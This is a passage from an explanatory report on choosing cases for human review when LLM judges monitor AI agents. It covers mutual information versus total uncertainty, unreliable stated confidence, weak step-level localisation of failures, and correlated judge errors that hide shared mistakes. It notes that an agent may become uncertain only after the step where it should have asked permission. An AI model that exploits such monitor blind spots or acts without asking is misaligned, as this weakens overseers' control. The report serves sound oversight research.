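Lail (2026) tested this kind of selection with a single judge in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*. The method counts the judge's prediction as a certain number of human labels, adds any real labels, and calculates how much information one more label would provide. Suppose the judge predicts an even split and its prediction counts as five labels. One more label would provide about 0.13 bits if there are no real labels yet, and about 0.05 bits if ten reviewers have already split five to five. The total uncertainty is 1 bit in both cases, so a rule based on the total would rank them equally.

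Lail used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labeled by 100 people according to whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Using mutual information to choose 10% of the pairs for more labels removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for total uncertainty and 14.3 for simply choosing the pairs with the fewest labels. Most of the benefit therefore came from counting how many labels each pair already had. The result also concerns judgments about language rather than about what is permitted.

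In a second experiment, Lail had GPT-5.6 Terra predict the rolls of weighted dice from written descriptions. The model's average stated confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the weighting and 15 when it made the weighting clear. Selecting cases by stated confidence would have been no better than selecting them at random.

An accurate forecast of failure doesn't show at which step help would be useful. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, gave agents advice or corrections at every possible step of 1,864 runs and recorded how each change affected the outcome. Uncertainty scores could detect which runs would fail, with an AUROC of up to 0.73. Within a failed run, however, the best score's ranking of the steps correlated only weakly with how much help at each step improved the outcome (median correlation 0.15). They measured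 task success, but the same problem could arise with permission, because an agent may be least certain long after the step at which it should have asked.

### When the judges share a mistake

Mutual information comes from disagreement, so it is zero when all the judges make the same mistake with the same confidence. An earlier section described how ensembles of reward models share errors, and judges from different companies do too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 sentence pairs of the kind Lail used. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

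9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The nine models gave the same label to 319 pairs, and 29 of those labels contradicted the majority of the 100 human raters. Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all make the same mistake. A company that reviewed only the cases where its judges disagreed would miss all 29.

The engineer should therefore spend some of her time reviewing a random sample of all commands, including those on which the judges agree. Random cases also give an unbiased test of calibration, whereas cases chosen for disagreement are harder than average. If 10 of her 50 daily reviews are random cases, she will need 60 working days to complete the 600 clean reviews that a bound of about 0.5% requires.
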